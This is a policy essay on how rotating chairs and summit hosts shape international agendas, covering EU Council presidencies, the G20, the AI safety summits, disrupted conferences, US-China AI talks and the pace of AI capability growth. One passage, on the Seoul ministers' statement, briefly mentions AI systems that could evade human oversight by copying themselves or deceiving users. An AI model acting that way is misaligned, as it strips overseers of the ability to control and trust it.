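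*The Presidency of the Council of the European Union* (Häge 2019), a review of the research, describes cases of all three. In 1999 Finland established the "Northern Dimension", a policy for the EU's relations with its northern neighbours. It put the policy in its work programme and on the agendas of several groups of ministers, and organised a conference about it. Earlier that year, after governments had informally agreed on a law on scrapped cars, Germany put off the formal adoption until the end of its term and used the time to gather enough allies to block it. When Britain took over the presidency in 1992, it stalled negotiations on a law on working hours, to which it had serious objections.

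Despite the delays, the Council adopted both laws, the one on working hours in 1993 and the one on cars in 2000. Finland's success also came after years of preparation, so the presidency gave it a chance to finish existing work rather than start something new.

A presidency of the EU Council can delay an item for six months at most, so other governments rarely think the schedule is worth contesting. They may even prefer a delay to negotiating under a chair they don't trust. Under the Council's own handbook, a presidency may set priorities but should stay neutral in negotiations. Häge accordingly distinguishes scheduling power, or control over what the Council spends its time on, from proposal-making power, or the ability to move a law's content towards what the chair wants.

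### How much difference does the chair make?

Meeting time is the most direct measure of scheduling power. Häge (2017), in *The scheduling power of the EU Council Presidency*, used the Council's records of working party meetings from 1995 to 2014. He calculated what share of each month's meeting time went to each of 17 policy areas, removed the long-term trend, and split the remaining variation into differences between presidencies, seasonal patterns and everything else. The part that coincides with changes of presidency is

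$\dfrac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_m^2+\sigma_e^2}$,

where $\sigma_p^2$ is the variance between presidencies, $\sigma_m^2$ the variance between months of the year, and $\sigma_e^2$ the rest.

The result was 37% for research policy and 28% or 29% for telecommunications, development and fisheries. It was 10% for transport, 6% for education and culture, and zero for the environment. In research, a typical presidency raised or lowered the subject's share of meeting time by 31% of its average. If research normally took up 3% of the time, it might get 2% under one presidency and 4% under another.

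Häge calls this a "hoop test". If he had found no effect in any area, he could have rejected the idea that presidencies steer the Council's attention. Finding an effect is weaker evidence, because he had no direct measure of what each presidency wanted, and a crisis that happened to last about six months would look like a presidency's influence in his data.

The zero for the environment may be the most useful result for anyone designing a forum. A single working party handled all of the EU's domestic environmental policy and by convention met every week, so the chair had little left to decide. This is only one policy area, but it suggests that a fixed meeting schedule can keep a subject on the agenda even when the chair would rather discuss something else.

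Spending time on a subject doesn't guarantee laws, however. *Steering the Union* (Warntjen, 2007) looked at environmental legislation from 1984 to 2001 and argued that presidencies do steer it towards their national priorities. Warntjen's doctoral thesis, *Through the Needles Eye*, analyses the same subject and years in detail. He judged how much each government cared about the environment from its parties' election manifestos, then counted the pending environmental proposals the Council dealt with during each presidency.

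In the model with all his control variables, Warntjen reports 15.7% more legislative activity for each standard deviation of the presidency's interest (coefficient 0.146; $e^{0.146} = 1.157$). A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly no effect to 34% more activity. This model covers only 28 of the 35 presidencies, because he left out two outliers, one case with doubtful data and the most recent years. In his simplest model, which includes all 35, the estimated effect is about 1% and is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

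Warntjen's result is therefore fragile, but it doesn't contradict Häge's. A chair can use the same weekly meetings to push different proposals.

Thomson (2008), in *The council presidency in the European Union*, found that a government also gets a law closer to what it wants if it holds the presidency when the law is adopted. He used 66 Commission proposals from around 1999 to 2001, for which experts had placed each government's position and the final outcome on a scale from 0 to 100. He controlled for how extreme each government's position was and how much voting power it had. The result was significant at the 10% level, which is a fairly lenient test.

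Warntjen (2008), in *The Council Presidency*, objected that distances on these scales mean different things on different issues. In one education law, 100 points separated no funding from €2.5 billion on one issue, and separated two phrases on another. He used the same data but asked only whether a government did better on each issue than a bargaining model predicted. One of his models assumes that governments bargain hard, and the other that they look for a compromise.

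| Model | Chance that an ordinary member beats the prediction | Chance for the member in the chair at the final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Hard bargaining | 14.5% | 30.8% |
| Compromise | 28.2% | 43.7% |

These figures are for governments without the Commission's support. Holding the presidency in the final stage helped nearly as much as having that support, but holding it in earlier stages had no reliable benefit.

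Part of this advantage may be an illusion, as Häge's review explains, because presidencies help to decide when a law is ready for adoption. Suppose ten laws are nearly finished and five of them suit the presidency, which can't change the content of any. If it finishes four of the five it likes and one of the others, 80% of the laws adopted during its term will suit it, compared with 50% of all ten. It will look like a skilled negotiator even though it only influenced the timing. Findings about money are somewhat harder to explain by timing. Häge cites studies showing that member states receive a larger share of the EU budget if they hold the presidency during the budget negotiations, and that they use their term to direct more development aid to their former colonies.

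### Three presidencies with one programme

Javier Solana, who ran the EU Council's secretariat, complained in 2001 that each presidency was tempted "to stamp their particular priorities on the Union". Since January 2007, groups of three successive presidencies have had to agree on a joint 18-month programme. Ireland, Lithuania and Greece share the current programme, which runs from July 2026 to the end of 2027. The Irish EU Presidency's *Trio programme* gives its purpose as continuity.

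The best evidence that joint programmes work comes from van Gruisen (2019), in *The Trio Presidency and the Efficiency of Council Decision-Making*. He measured how long the Council took to reach a first agreement on 1,927 proposals made between 2000 and 2012. At any given moment, a proposal that was still waiting had a 38% to 51% higher chance of agreement under the joint programmes than before, depending on the model. If that chance stayed constant over time, the average wait would be 28% to 34% shorter. Disagreement between governments slowed proposals before 2007 but not afterwards.

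The main weakness is that van Gruisen counts every proposal made since January 2007 as having had a joint programme, so his estimate could include the effect of anything else that sped up the Council after that date. He checked one other possible cause, the growing use of early deals with the European Parliament, by looking only at laws for which such deals were impossible, and the result held. Bulgaria and Romania also joined the EU on the day the programmes began, but two extra governments should have slowed the Council down. When he compared monthly averages before and after the change, the drop was about 16% and significant only at the 10% level. A simpler regression gave a similar estimate that was not statistically significant.

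People who have worked in these groups of three are less impressed. For *Not Much Beyond the Common Programme*, Grumbinaite interviewed representatives of three recent groups. Most saw few benefits, and many described the joint programme as a formality. Much of the real cooperation was between countries with consecutive turns, even if they belonged to different groups.

Individual presidencies still favour particular subjects. *The rotating Presidency of the Council of the EU*, a study of presidency programmes from 1997 to 2017, found that some subjects stay on the agenda whoever is in the chair, while the attention given to others depends on the presidency. But the joint programme seems to give its members a stake in the results. Van Gruisen, Vangerven and Crombez (2017) analysed votes on 1,038 laws and found that governments were more likely to vote in favour while they belonged to a group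 of three. Holding the chair did not increase that likelihood further.

The interviews and the statistics are compatible if the programme mostly helps laws that were already making progress. A proposal can pass faster because three governments have listed it, even if their diplomats found drafting the programme tedious. Governments gave up rotation where they wanted continuity over many years. Since 2009, a president with a term of two and a half years has chaired the meetings of EU leaders, and the EU's foreign policy chief has chaired those of foreign ministers.

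Velasco and colleagues want three AI summit hosts to plan together, as the Council's three presidencies do. But those presidencies have thousands of pages of pending law to plan around and a permanent staff to remind them of it. AI summit hosts would have to agree on what work to do before they could divide it.

### The G20 in 2025 and 2026

The G20 has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. Each year's presidency writes the programme, hosts the meetings and sends the invitations, and the other members rely on custom to restrain it.

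South Africa held the G20 presidency in 2025 and chose the theme "Solidarity, Equality, Sustainability", with priorities that included debt relief and climate finance. The United States, the group's largest economy and next president, boycotted the leaders' summit in Johannesburg that November and opposed any declaration in the G20's name. The other leaders adopted one on the first day anyway, though Argentina did not endorse it. South Africa therefore kept its agenda, but without US participation in the summit.

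Washington narrowed the G20 agenda to economic growth, to be pursued mainly through deregulation, energy supplies and new technology. Patrick (2026) reported in July, in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, that sources thought the Americans had hollowed out the agenda and saw the summit mainly as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet.

The United States also changed the guest list for the G20 leaders' summit in Miami, on 14 and 15 December 2026, leaving out South Africa and adding Poland, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026). Fitzgerald and Massoud (2026) report in *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit* that the heads of the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the United Nations weren't invited either. A week before the summit, Imray (2026), in *Why the Trump administration has barred South Africa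 from the G20 summit*, traced the exclusion of South Africa, a G20 member, to its diplomatic falling-out with the United States since President Trump's return to office.

The Russian newspaper Izvestia reported in August that most G20 members opposed the attempt to isolate South Africa. Izvestia supports the Russian government and has an interest in making Washington look isolated. Even if the report is right, the opposition did not change the guest list. An EU presidency could not exclude a member state in this way, because every member state has a seat in the Council by treaty.

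*所有国际组织都被拒之门外，特朗普为何把G20开成“闭门会”？* (2026), a commentary from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), notes that the heads of international organisations attended the G20 by informal custom. It argues that if one host can end that custom alone, future summits may change with each host's politics. It adds that leaders who want to discuss debt or financial stability will have to do so without the IMF's data and staff.

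The G20's troika offered little protection. As the previous host, South Africa should have been one of its three members in 2026, but the Americans excluded it even though it was supposed to hand over its work. Rotation does give some protection, because Britain takes over the presidency in 2027 and can invite South Africa back. Similarly, later EU presidencies could take up the laws that Germany and Britain had delayed.

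### The AI summits, host by host

An AI summit host has even fewer rules to follow. The series has no members, so a government that isn't invited has no right to attend. It also has no list of pending business, so a subject that one host drops doesn't carry over to the next host's agenda.

For the Bletchley Park summit, Britain chose a short guest list and a narrow subject, the risks of frontier AI. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, invited China despite objections from within his party. The 28 countries present and the European Union endorsed a warning that the most capable systems could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". On the second day, Britain held discussions on testing new systems with a smaller group that did not include China.

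South Korea made innovation and inclusivity official themes alongside safety. On 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union endorsed the Seoul Declaration after a video session. China did not take part in that session, which mostly explains its absence from the declaration. China did attend the ministers' session the next day but did not join the 27 countries and the European Union that signed the ministers' statement, which looks much more like a refusal.

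France spread the Paris summit's programme over five subjects: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. By the end of the summit on 11 February 2025, about 60 countries and organisations, including China and India, had signed the final statement. In its short passage on trust and safety, the signatories praised the two earlier summits but named only one risk, to the integrity of information. The United States and Britain refused to sign. In his speech, JD Vance, the American vice-president, warned against excessive regulation. One of Britain's objections was that the statement did too little about national security.

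India organised the New Delhi summit around "People, Planet and Progress" and divided the work into seven themes, one of which was safe and trusted AI. When the declaration came out on 21 February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations had endorsed it. Later in 2026, the total stood at 91 countries and organisations.

| Summit | Declared theme | Frontier risk in the main text | Endorsements | United States | China |
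|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | Safety of frontier AI | The main subject | 28 countries and the EU (November 2023) | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, leaders | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | One of three themes | 10 countries and the EU (21 May 2024) | Yes | No |
| Seoul, ministers | The same | A detailed passage on severe risks | 27 countries and the EU (22 May 2024) | Yes | No |
| Paris | Five subjects, from work to governance | Almost absent | About 60 in total (11 February 2025) | No | Yes |
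| New Delhi | People, Planet and Progress | Little, under one of seven themes | 88 in total (21 February 2026), later 91 | Yes | Yes |

India had a serious case for its broad agenda. The New Delhi summit was the first in the series to be held in the Global South, and Indian officials argued that the benefits of AI should reach countries that lack the computing power, data and trained staff to develop it. The consultations before the UN Dialogue showed that many governments share India's priorities. Indian officials could also point out that safety still had its own working group. But safety had to compete with six other themes for the attention of ministers who were in New Delhi for a few days, and it is hard to see how they could have produced a detailed text on severe risks.

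### Was it the host or the politics?

France's agenda is the best evidence that hosts shape what a summit covers. France settled on a broad programme during 2024, before Donald Trump won the American election that November, so his victory can't explain why safety became one subject among many in Paris. The agenda had already begun to widen in Seoul, while the American administration that had endorsed the Bletchley Park declaration was still in office.

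Hosts seem to have less influence over who signs. After the change of administration in Washington, even a better French host probably could not have won an American signature. India did win one a year later, though American policy had hardly softened. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led the delegation to New Delhi, told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI. The rank of a delegation is evidently a poor guide to what its government will accept, since the vice-president had gone to Paris and refused to sign, while the United States endorsed the New Delhi text after sending a lower-ranking official.

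The host seems to decide most of the agenda, while politics in the largest countries determines much of who signs the result. These influences are hard to separate completely because hosts have politics of their own. France and India both wanted investment in their AI industries, as did many of the governments they invited. Interest in AI as a source of growth was rising almost everywhere by 2025, so a different host that year might also have put more emphasis on growth.

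The host's influence is harder to isolate when governments volunteer to host. EU member states take the presidency in an order they fixed years earlier, so a government can't choose to be in the chair when its favourite subject is gaining attention. Researchers therefore have a reasonable chance of separating the chair's effect from everything else. A government offers to host an AI summit, however, because it already wants something from it. If a country that cares about economic growth volunteers and the summit focuses on growth, the host has certainly shaped the agenda, but the same wider trend may have produced both the agenda and the offer.

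An EU proposal also remains pending when a chair neglects it, whereas an AI summit host need not return to a subject that the previous host neglected. After Britain stopped work on the EU's working hours law, the next presidencies took up the proposal within months. When France gave frontier risk little space on its summit agenda, safety researchers had to wait a year for the next summit, and India, as host, had no obligation to bring the subject back.

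### Did broader support cost content?

The number of endorsements rose from 29 to 91 while frontier risk went from the main subject to a minor one. In New Delhi, the host probably did gain support by weakening the text, since the United States accepted a version that required very little of it. But the table doesn't establish that every host made this trade.

The number of signatures exaggerates the trade-off between content and support, though, because it depends on how many governments the host invited. Every government at Bletchley Park endorsed the declaration, so Britain could have got more signatures only by inviting more governments. France invited about 90 countries and about 60 signed, roughly two-thirds, even though its text had much less about severe risks. If weaker content reliably increased support, at least as large a share should have signed in Paris as at Bletchley Park.

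Paris also shows that countries can refuse to sign for different reasons, and that a host that replaces a difficult subject with several others may face new objections. The statement covered environmental sustainability and gave the United Nations a prominent role. The new American administration disagreed with France about both, and cutting the passages on frontier risk could not resolve that disagreement. Britain wanted more on security.

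The ministers' statement in Seoul is an even clearer exception. It had more than twice as many signatories as the leaders' declaration of the day before, and it was more specific about danger. It named AI systems that could help people obtain chemical or biological weapons, and systems that could evade human oversight, including by copying themselves or deceiving their users. Twenty-seven countries signed it, including India, Kenya and Indonesia, but China did not. The statement is still a precedent for a host that wants both detail and a fairly wide group of signatories.

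Seoul also suggests that a host can get around the problem by asking everybody to endorse a general declaration and inviting a smaller group to sign a more demanding text. The risk is that governments will sign only the general declaration, though the public could then see which ones had declined the other text.

### What Switzerland has planned for Geneva

Switzerland has made the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI one of its two priorities for the June 2027 summit, which gives safety a larger share of the agenda than it had in New Delhi. But the summit could still avoid frontier AI, whose potential capabilities were the focus at Bletchley Park, because "safe use" could mean little more than advice to hospitals and banks on buying AI products.

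The open preparatory events give people who want more discussion of severe risks an early chance to ask for it, though they will be competing with everyone else who wants something on the programme. Switzerland is a small country without a leading AI developer, so it may find it easier than France or India did to keep the meeting from becoming a trade fair, but it has less influence if a large government objects to the draft.

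The Geneva summit will be a better test of a host's influence than any summit so far, because the American administration will be the same one that refused to sign the Paris statement but signed the one in New Delhi. If Switzerland gets that administration to endorse a text that names severe risks from frontier AI, it will be hard to argue that American politics has ruled out such a text since 2025. A vague text would be harder to interpret unless the Swiss published their earlier drafts, because outsiders would not know whether the hosts had asked for stronger wording.

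## What happens after a meeting is postponed, boycotted or suspended?

Since 2019, protests, a pandemic and a war have all stopped governments from meeting when or where they had planned. If regular meetings sustain cooperation, these disruptions should have done some damage.

The pandemic is the fairer test, because it closed conference centres whether the talks inside were going well or badly. When governments stop meeting because they have fallen out, the quarrel could explain both the empty room and whatever goes wrong afterwards. (The 16-month gap before the Geneva AI summit is neither of these, because the hosts planned it.)

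| Disruption | Cause | Participation before and after | Result before | Result after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate conference COP25, moved from Chile to Madrid in 2019 | Protests in Chile | Over 20,000 people both times | Most rules for the Paris Agreement (2018) | No rules on carbon markets |
| Climate conference COP26, moved from 2020 to 2021 | Pandemic | Over 20,000 people, then 38,457 | No rules on carbon markets | Carbon market rules and the Glasgow Climate Pact |
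| NPT review conference, moved from 2020 to 2022 | Pandemic | All five recognised nuclear-weapon states both times | No final document (2015) | No final document |
| Biodiversity conference COP15, moved from 2020 to 2022 | Pandemic | Most of the 196 parties both times | A plan for negotiating new targets (2018) | 23 targets for 2030 |
| World Trade Organization (WTO) ministerial, moved from 2020 to 2022 | Pandemic | Most of the 164 members both times | No joint declaration (2017) | Agreements on fishing subsidies and vaccine patents |
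| Arctic Council, paused in March 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | Eight governments, then seven, then eight again online | A declaration and a ten-year plan (2021) | A short joint statement (2023) |
| US–China government talks on AI, May 2024 to September 2026 | Political | Diplomats and technical experts, then the heads of the trade teams | No agreement | Plans for another round and a channel for reporting incidents |

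### Why three of the four postponed conferences succeeded

Three of the four conferences that the pandemic delayed ended in agreement, while only one of the four forums had reached agreement at its previous meeting. This comparison alone does not show that a delay helps a forum.

Extra preparation may be one reason the postponed biodiversity conference reached an agreement. Governments had planned three meetings of the working group drafting the new targets, and ended up holding five. Even so, the Chinese president of the conference declared the text adopted in the middle of the night in Montreal, moments after the Democratic Republic of the Congo had objected to it. The president of the NPT review conference also had more than two extra years to consult governments, but the conference still failed, so extra time is not enough by itself.

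The delays also changed the politics of the meetings. COP26 was due to open on 9 November 2020, five days after the United States formally left the Paris Agreement. By the time governments met in Glasgow a year later, President Biden had rejoined the agreement and promised to halve American emissions. The WTO was also lucky. In late 2020 it had no director-general, because the Trump administration was blocking the candidate most other members supported. Biden dropped the objection, and she ran its postponed meeting in 2022.

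The same kind of delay badly hurt the NPT review conference. After several changes of date, it was due to open on 4 January 2022, but organisers postponed it again a few days beforehand because of a new COVID-19 variant. Russia invaded Ukraine in February and seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in March. When the conference met in August, Russia blocked the final document over its wording about the plant. A January conference might still have failed, but over a different issue, because Russia had not yet seized the plant.

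The pandemic also added to the trade ministers' agenda. In October 2020, four months after the ministers were originally due to meet, India and South Africa asked the WTO to suspend patents on Covid-19 vaccines and treatments. A meeting held on time therefore couldn't have produced the compromise on vaccine patents that counts as one of the successes of 2022.

Chance could also explain the better results after a delay. The four forums reached agreement at four of the eight meetings held before and after the delay. If those four successes had been distributed at random, at least three would have come after the delay 24% of the time. A run of bad meetings is also likely to be followed by a better one, simply because forums that have just failed have more room to improve.

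Four cases are too few to show whether postponing a meeting makes agreement more likely. Even if postponement raised the chance of agreement from 50% to 75%, a huge effect, researchers would need about 58 postponed conferences and 58 held on time to have an 80% chance of detecting it with a standard statistical test. They would also have to use the same definition of agreement for all 116. Gray's data on economic organisations cover enough bodies for a study of that size, but she didn't compare cancelled meetings with ones that went ahead.

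### What governments left until the meeting

The postponements are more informative about a narrower question, which is whether governments do the work when the deadline stays and the meeting disappears.

The Paris Agreement's timetable called for new or updated climate pledges by the end of 2020, and postponing the Glasgow conference did not change that deadline. By the UN climate secretariat's count, 75 parties had filed a pledge by the end of the year. The number had risen to 151 by the first days of the conference, ten months later. Although governments could file at any time, about half of those 151 missed the official deadline but filed in time for the meeting. The pandemic was a reasonable excuse for the delay, and the change of American president gave some governments a reason to wait. But governments missed the February 2025 deadline for the next round of pledges by even more, when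 there was no pandemic to explain the delay.

A substitute meeting seems to have had some of the same effect. Britain, France and the UN held an online climate summit on 12 December 2020, the fifth anniversary of the Paris Agreement. Britain announced its new target eight days before the summit, and European Union leaders agreed on theirs one day before it. The EU had been working on its target for months and wanted it settled by the end of the year, so the summit probably affected the timing of the EU's agreement more than the size of its target.

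In another example, WTO members missed the 2020 deadline for ending harmful fishing subsidies, which governments had set as part of the UN's development goals. They reached a deal only when their ministers met in June 2022. Global biodiversity targets also expired in 2020, and the world went about two years without new ones. That case looks similar but is weaker evidence, because only a formal conference could adopt the replacements.

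This supports the idea that a meeting can be a forcing function, as Velasco and colleagues argue for the AI summits, but it doesn't show that the effect lasts. Governments at the Glasgow conference asked each other to revisit their 2030 targets by the end of 2022. Only 24 had submitted anything new by late September of that year, even though the next annual conference was scheduled just before the deadline.

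### Who could not get there

Attendance totals can mislead, as the Glasgow conference shows. In *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP26?*, McSweeney (2021) counted 39,509 people on the provisional list, more than at any earlier climate conference. He warned that travel problems might keep many at home, but the final count was 38,457, a drop of under 3%.

The people missing from that record crowd came disproportionately from a few places. Kiribati, a Pacific state that may lose much of its land to the sea, registered nobody, after bringing around 20 people on average to the previous five conferences. It relied on officials already posted abroad. Vanuatu and Samoa registered teams but kept them at home, for fear of bringing the virus back to islands that had so far escaped it. Women's share of the average national delegation also fell from 38% to 35%, after rising over the history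 of the conferences, for reasons McSweeney doesn't establish.

Britain offered vaccines to delegates and paid for the quarantine of many who came from poorer countries, but these measures could not help governments that worried mainly about the journey home.

The WTO instead postponed its ministerial, which had been rescheduled for 30 November 2021 in Geneva. It did so four days before the meeting, after Switzerland restricted travel from southern Africa and elsewhere. The director-general said ministers who had to join by video would not be on an equal footing with those in the room. Waiting another six months delayed the fisheries deal but let those ministers take part in it. Small states might reasonably disagree about whether it is better to postpone or go ahead, since the Pacific islands also had an interest in prompt climate action.

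The missed year did not break the habit of attending either. McSweeney (2022), in *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP27?*, counted more than 33,000 registrations for the following conference in Egypt, with record numbers from African countries. The African location probably affected turnout more than the earlier delay did.

### A conference moved with a month's notice

Chile withdrew as host of COP25 on 30 October 2019, after weeks of protests over the cost of living and inequality. Spain offered Madrid the next day, and the conference opened there on 2 December, the date originally planned for Santiago, with Chile still holding the presidency.

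The logistics were remarkably successful, but the negotiations went poorly. They ran almost two days over time, and governments failed to agree on rules for trading emissions cuts between countries. Governments did adopt a plan on gender and climate, and set up a network to connect countries suffering climate damage with technical help.

Governments had already failed to agree on the same carbon market rules in Poland in 2018, at a conference held as planned, so the move from Santiago was probably not to blame. Brazil and Australia, among others, wanted rules that their critics considered full of loopholes, and they would have wanted the same rules if the conference had stayed in Santiago.

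Moving the conference from Santiago to Madrid mainly burdened people outside the negotiations. South American groups that could have reached Santiago by bus now needed transatlantic flights and hotels. The Swedish activist Greta Thunberg, who doesn't fly, had already crossed the Atlantic for the conference and had to find a yacht to take her back. Campaigners held alternative gatherings in both cities.

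About 7,400 people from non-governmental organisations took part in Madrid, and about 11,700 registered for Glasgow. The difference can't be attributed to the move, because the Glasgow conference was much bigger in every respect and the totals don't separate Chilean community groups from European ones. Governments had less trouble because they had travel budgets and embassies in Madrid, and the negotiations went ahead with the usual parties.

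### Meetings that go ahead without a major power

A boycott differs from a postponement because the other countries can still meet. The United States sent no delegation to the 2025 climate conference in Belém, but 194 of the 198 parties registered, according to Carbon Brief's *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP30?*. The US absence barely affected the breadth of attendance, but it meant the 2025 conference lacked the government responsible for more than a tenth of the world's emissions.

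Where a forum decides by consensus, an absent government can't object. The remaining members may therefore find agreement easier after a boycott, but the agreement may be worth less. G20 leaders met without the United States in Johannesburg and adopted a declaration. The United States was also absent from the climate talks in Belém that month, but the governments there still couldn't agree on a plan for moving away from fossil fuels, because the main opponents of such a plan attended.

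Skipping a meeting can also make it easier for a rival to promote its own plans there. Tanner and colleagues note that the United States skipped the leaders' session of the 2025 Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, where Xi Jinping promoted his plan for the World AI Cooperation Organization. An American president at the session would not have stopped Xi from making his case, but might have offered the other leaders an alternative.

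### The Arctic Council without Russia

The Arctic Council brings together the eight states with territory in the Arctic and six organisations of Indigenous peoples. It cannot make binding rules and does not deal with military matters. Six groups of officials and scientists do most of its work, studying subjects such as pollution, wildlife and shipping. Russia held the two-year chair when it invaded Ukraine, and on 3 March 2022 the other seven governments said they would stop taking part in meetings.

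The Council came back in stages:

- June 2022: the seven resumed projects that did not involve Russia, roughly 70 out of about 130
- May 2023: Norway took over the chair at an online meeting, and all eight governments agreed on a short statement
- August 2023: the eight agreed that the working groups could take decisions in writing, which let projects involving Russia restart
- February 2024: they agreed to resume working group meetings, by video
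- May 2025: Norway passed the chair to the Kingdom of Denmark, again online and with a statement from all eight

A little over half of the projects were back after three months, but the working groups waited almost two years to meet again. Diplomacy recovered less. Ministers adopted a declaration and a ten-year plan in Reykjavik in 2021, and nothing as substantial has followed. The eight states had also negotiated three binding agreements through the Council, on search and rescue, oil spills and scientific cooperation. The last dates from 2017, so the pause can't explain why there was no fourth agreement in the years before it.

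Counting projects also understates what the scientists lost. Russia has about half of the Arctic coastline, and a study of thawing ground may continue on schedule but get worse without current Russian measurements. The Indigenous organisations, some of which represent people on both sides of the Russian border, complained because the seven governments had not consulted them before stopping work.

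The Council kept its members through a war between one of them and a country that the others were arming, which is encouraging for supporters of regular meetings. Sceptics could answer that its projects restarted well before its meetings did. The Council probably survived because it had a good deal of technical work under way that its members wanted finished, a permanent secretariat in Norway, and a schedule for handing over the chair that forced all eight to deal with each other in May 2023. It is hard to say when any of them would have approached the others without that date.

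If governments cancelled the Geneva AI summit, the AI safety institutes could continue their joint testing, much as the Arctic scientists continued their projects. But nobody would have to arrange another summit by a set date.

### Twenty-eight months between American and Chinese talks on AI

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy officials who wanted the United States to relax its export controls on chips. Later that year the two governments agreed to arrange a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, but none had taken place when Biden left office in January 2025.

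The leaders made more progress than their officials when Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The officials' talks in Geneva may have helped prepare this agreement, but it shows that the two countries could still agree on an AI issue while the dialogue was idle.

Unofficial talks filled some of the gap. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have run a Track 2 dialogue, between experts and former officials, since October 2019 (Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026)). The thirteenth round took place in Dubai in November 2025, an average of about one round every six months. More than 30 people, including a former senior Pentagon official, worked through specific scenarios and compared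 what each side means by "loss of control" (Tsinghua CISS, 2025).

Two other series touched on AI. Participants in a dialogue on the digital economy met in October 2024 and in 2025, and discussed proposals for more contact between the two governments (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025)). AI was also on the agenda when Chinese officials and American experts held a semi-official meeting in Beijing in August 2026 (MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026)).

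Talks like these can preserve a shared vocabulary, but participants cannot commit their governments. Participants also tend to think well of the talks. R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in a Track 2 dialogue, stresses the value of sustained contact in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). The former American officials whom Chow (2026) quotes in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* argue on more practical grounds that safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, which would be useful even if the two sides never agreed on anything.

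Official talks resumed slowly. After Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, The Next Web reported that the governments were considering regular talks on AI risk but had no schedule, working group or signed text. The following week, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to launch a dialogue (The Standard, *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*, 2026). The first session took place that September, during the eighth round of trade negotiations. Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and American treasury secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. They far outrank the officials who met in Geneva, though neither is a specialist in AI.

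Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the "first dialogue" on AI under the trade talks. That is accurate, and it also suggests how little the new talks built on the old ones. Two days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, the governments announced another round for November and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

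A week before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the American side expected the two countries to use the November round to share testing methods and set up a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Bessent said after the meeting that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

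The Chinese account is less detailed. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the countries should work together against safety risks and keep AI under human control. It attributes no promise on military AI to either leader. Trump warned at the meeting that regulation could hold back innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Neither Bessent's remarks nor the Chinese account mentions that the November round of the dialogue took place or that the incident channel is working.

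The 28 months without official talks caused no obvious harm. The 2024 session had achieved so little that there was not much to lose, and the understanding Bessent describes builds on a subject the leaders had already covered in Lima. But AI systems became far more capable in those months, and if one had caused a serious cross-border incident, officials on both sides would have had to improvise a response.

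The new arrangement ties AI to trade. This link helped it start, because the trade teams were already meeting regularly and could add AI to their agenda, but it could also cause the talks to collapse. In September the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), and its future was still undecided when they left Shenzhen. They are due to meet again at the G20 in Miami in mid-December. If the truce collapses, the incident channel will be most useful if officials can still use it after the trade negotiators stop talking to each other.

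## Can any meeting schedule keep pace with AI?

Governments at a summit have to deal with whatever AI developers have built since the last one, so a long gap matters more when the technology is moving quickly. The best-known measure of that speed comes from METR, which gives AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) a set of software tasks and times skilled people on most of them. It then fits a curve to each agent's results:

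$p = 1/(1+(t/h)^{\beta})$

Here $p$ is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, $h$, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites a finding that this horizon doubles every four to seven months. If two summits are $g$ months apart and the doubling time is $d$ months, the horizon grows by a factor of $2^{g/d}$ between them.

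| Interval | Months | Doublings | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park to Seoul | 6.6 | 0.9 to 1.7 | 1.9 to 3.2 times |
| Seoul to Paris | 8.7 | 1.2 to 2.2 | 2.4 to 4.5 times |
| Paris to New Delhi | 12.2 | 1.7 to 3.0 | 3.3 to 8.3 times |
| New Delhi to Geneva | 16.1 | 2.3 to 4.0 | 4.9 to 16 times |

The range is wide partly because progress has sped up. A chart in the panel's report gives a doubling time of 6.6 months, falling to 4.6 months since October 2024. At those rates, there was about one doubling between Bletchley Park and Seoul, and there will be about 3.5 between New Delhi and Geneva if the recent trend continues. The later gap is 2.4 times as long as the earlier one but contains about 3.5 times as many doublings.

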